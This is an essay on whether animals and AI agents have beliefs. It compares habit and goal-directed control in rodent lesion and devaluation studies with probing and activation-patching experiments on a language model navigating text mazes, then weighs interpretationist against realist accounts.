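In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) recorded from infralimbic cells in mice. When pressing was goal-directed, the cells' activity carried information about the outcome of a press, and they fired less when a press went unrewarded. This information disappeared when pressing was a habit. Barker and colleagues then used light to quieten the cells just as habitual mice pressed, which is a less crude intervention than permanent damage. The mice began to adjust again to a change in whether pressing brought the reward.

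A surprise can have a similar effect without any intervention in the brain. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment by Bouton and colleagues on rats that had pressed a lever for one food until pressing became a habit. Some of the rats then received a different food for a single session. After the experimenters made the rats averse to the original food, those that had received the different food pressed less, while the others kept pressing as before. Long training therefore doesn't necessarily erase what a rat has learned about the result of pressing.

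### Two processes, but not yet a belief

On this evidence, rats have at least two ways of controlling a lever press, which depend partly on different brain tissue. Rats with prelimbic damage press at a normal rate but don't adjust their pressing to the food's value. Rats with infralimbic damage still adjust to its value after training that makes other rats' pressing habitual. Neither habit alone nor belief and desire alone can explain both results.

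But the process that responds to value may still be an association. Suppose it is a link from pressing to pellets with a strength of 0.8, and the habit is a link from the lever to pressing, also with a strength of 0.8. Let w be the habit's share of control:

tendency to press = w × 0.8 + (1 − w) × 0.8 × value of the pellets

Suppose w is 0.2 after brief training and 1 after long training. If the pellets' value drops from 1 to 0, the tendency to press falls from 0.8 to 0.16 after brief training and stays at 0.8 after long training. If damage removes the link to pellets, the habit has full control, so w is 1 and the tendency stays at 0.8 after either amount of training. If damage removes the habit, w is 0 and the tendency falls from 0.8 to 0 when the pellets lose their value, again after either amount of training. Two links and a record of what the food is worth are therefore enough to reproduce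 all six results in the table.

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a much more detailed computer model of the circuits involved. While revising the paper, the modellers noticed that the model had also correctly predicted which of four kinds of brain damage interfere with learning an action. A theorist can make such correct predictions about anatomy without deciding whether rats have beliefs.

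### Reading a map from a language model

Researchers can record and change every number in an artificial network, which they can't do with a rat's brain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this access to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model is far from a simple learning system, but the methods would apply to simpler ones.

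The model received a text grid, with symbols for walls, open squares, a goal and its own position, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time. It chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7 per cent of the time on grids 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but in full mazes it chose the best move only 66.6 per cent of the time.

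Arghal and colleagues then altered the grids without making them harder. They mirrored and rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is the kind of variation Bennett recommended, because a fixed response to one familiar layout would probably have failed on the altered grids.

Adding a key had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that association was competing with the goal in the agent's instructions, much as a pigeon may peck at a lit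 disc even when pecking makes it lose food.

To find out what the agent "believed" about the grid, the researchers trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was in a given square from the square's coordinates and some of the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It tended to place the goal in several neighbouring squares, but its best guess was on average less than two squares out. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of another probe, which predicted the next move, rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

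The map might explain the agent's mistakes. If the goal is on the left but the agent's internal map puts it on the right, moving right is wrong on the real grid but correct on the map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the map the probe read. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

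The real grid accounted for about 87 per cent of the agent's moves, compared with 82.5 per cent for the probe's map. Arghal and colleagues attributed the difference to the map being limited to one square for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also gives any move more chances to count as correct. And because they had trained the probe to report the real grid, a misplaced goal on the map might be the probe's error rather than the agent's.

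### Why reading out is not enough

The probe shows that some of the model's activity varies with the position of the goal. In Dretske's terms, the activity indicates that position, but this doesn't show that the agent uses the activity. Similarly, a passenger can judge a car's speed from the noise of the tyres, but muffling the tyres wouldn't affect the cruise control, because it doesn't use sound.

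To test whether a state guides action, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the action changes to match. Arghal and colleagues tried this with pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, so that each grid required a different move. While the model was working on one grid, they replaced some of its activity with its activity from the other grid. If the model based its move on that activity, it should have made the move that suited the other grid.

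A language model processes text in many successive layers. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer at a time, including at the points where the probe had read the map, and the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. The move did change when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model had processed the grid or just before it answered. But the first replaces everything the model computed from the grid, which is close to giving it the other grid, and the second replaces everything it computed just before answering, which is close to replacing the answer.

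The agent may still use its map despite these failures. If several layers carry the same information, the other copies can still guide the agent's moves after one is overwritten. Arghal and colleagues think something like this happened, but they accept that they haven't yet established a causal link between the map and the moves. The effects of brain damage are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a rat may do well without one brain area only because another takes over.

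Intervention is still the stronger test, and it is strongest when it changes what an internal state represents instead of destroying that state. Damage can disrupt behaviour in many ways. If an experimenter changed only the agent's internal record of the goal's position, and the agent then headed for the new position, general damage would be a poor explanation.

Changing what a system reads differs from changing what happens inside it. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) altered information in several language models' prompts. When Jia removed the decisive piece, one model's accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.037. In another test, two models chose correctly every time when given only that piece, but it contained the code for the right action, so they might only have been copying it. Jia makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

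### A devaluation test for AI agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose an outcome devaluation experiment that would combine behaviour with intervention. They are interested in compulsive behaviour. In a study by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more often than healthy people for outcomes they had been told were now worthless. Perhaps their goal-directed control is weak, or perhaps their habits are too strong. The experiment would show which of these can produce the behaviour in an artificial agent:

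1. An agent learns from rewards how to respond to various cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer.
2. The experimenters make an outcome worthless. They either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment, or tell the agent that it no longer has any value.
3. The agent responds to the cues again, without feedback.
4. The experimenters test whether the agent knows which outcome each response earns. They also silence the internal pathway that leads directly from cue to response.

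| Why the agent keeps responding | After brief and long training | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | keeps responding after both | impaired | still keeps responding |
| Excessive habit | keeps responding only after long training | intact | stops |

Silencing the pathway corresponds to infralimbic damage in rats. It matters more for a language model than for a rat, because the model has learned from text that describes habits and devaluation, and might produce the expected behaviour by continuing a familiar story. If silencing changes the response while the prompt stays the same, the prompt can't account for the change. For the behavioural tests, Schulz and Scheuber would add a copy of the model that reads a description of the training without going through it. If that copy behaved in the same way, the description would be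 enough to produce the result.

They haven't run the experiment or any of its interventions. Silencing would require an agent whose habits and goal-directed control rely on separate parts, and they acknowledge that current designs rarely allow this. Setting the reward to zero seems a better way to devalue the outcome than telling the agent it is worthless, since the agent could take that statement as an instruction to stop.

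### Does it matter what is inside?

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief makes the best sense of what the system does and would do. Realists about mental states, such as Heyes and Dickinson, require an internal state that causes the behaviour. The table applies each view to some of the cases above.

| Case | Interpretationist | Realist |
|---|---|---|
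| Two learners behave alike in every possible test but work differently inside | They have the same beliefs | They may have different beliefs, or only one may have any |
| A rat with prelimbic damage presses for food it has had enough of | This pressing gives no reason to attribute a desire for the food | The rat may know what pressing brings, but that knowledge isn't controlling its pressing |
| A probe can read a map from an agent, but it is unclear whether the agent uses it | The map matters only if it helps to predict the agent's behaviour | The map isn't a belief unless it helps to cause the agent's behaviour |

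In practice, the two sides need each other's evidence. An interpretationist cares about what a system would do in untried circumstances, and measurements inside the system can be good evidence of that. For example, the infralimbic experiments suggest that a heavily trained rat's lever pressing could depend on its outcome again.

A realist can't identify a belief by looking at tissue. Researchers call the dorsomedial striatum part of a goal-directed system, for example, because animals with damage there fail behavioural tests. Verschure and colleagues, who want an account of the brain's mechanisms, concede that explaining goal-directed behaviour still depends on an observer's inferences about what the animal believes.

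A more precise experiment would narrow the disagreement without ending it. Suppose a rat has learned that a lever brings pellets and a chain brings sugar water, and an experimenter could swap the two records in its brain without affecting its appetite. If the rat was sick of pellets, it should now avoid the chain instead of the lever. If it did, that would show that the records are about particular outcomes and guide what the rat does. The interpretationist would have a new pattern of behaviour to explain, and the realist would have found an internal cause with the right content. But that cause could be an associative link, so the realist would still have to decide whether such a link counts as a belief.
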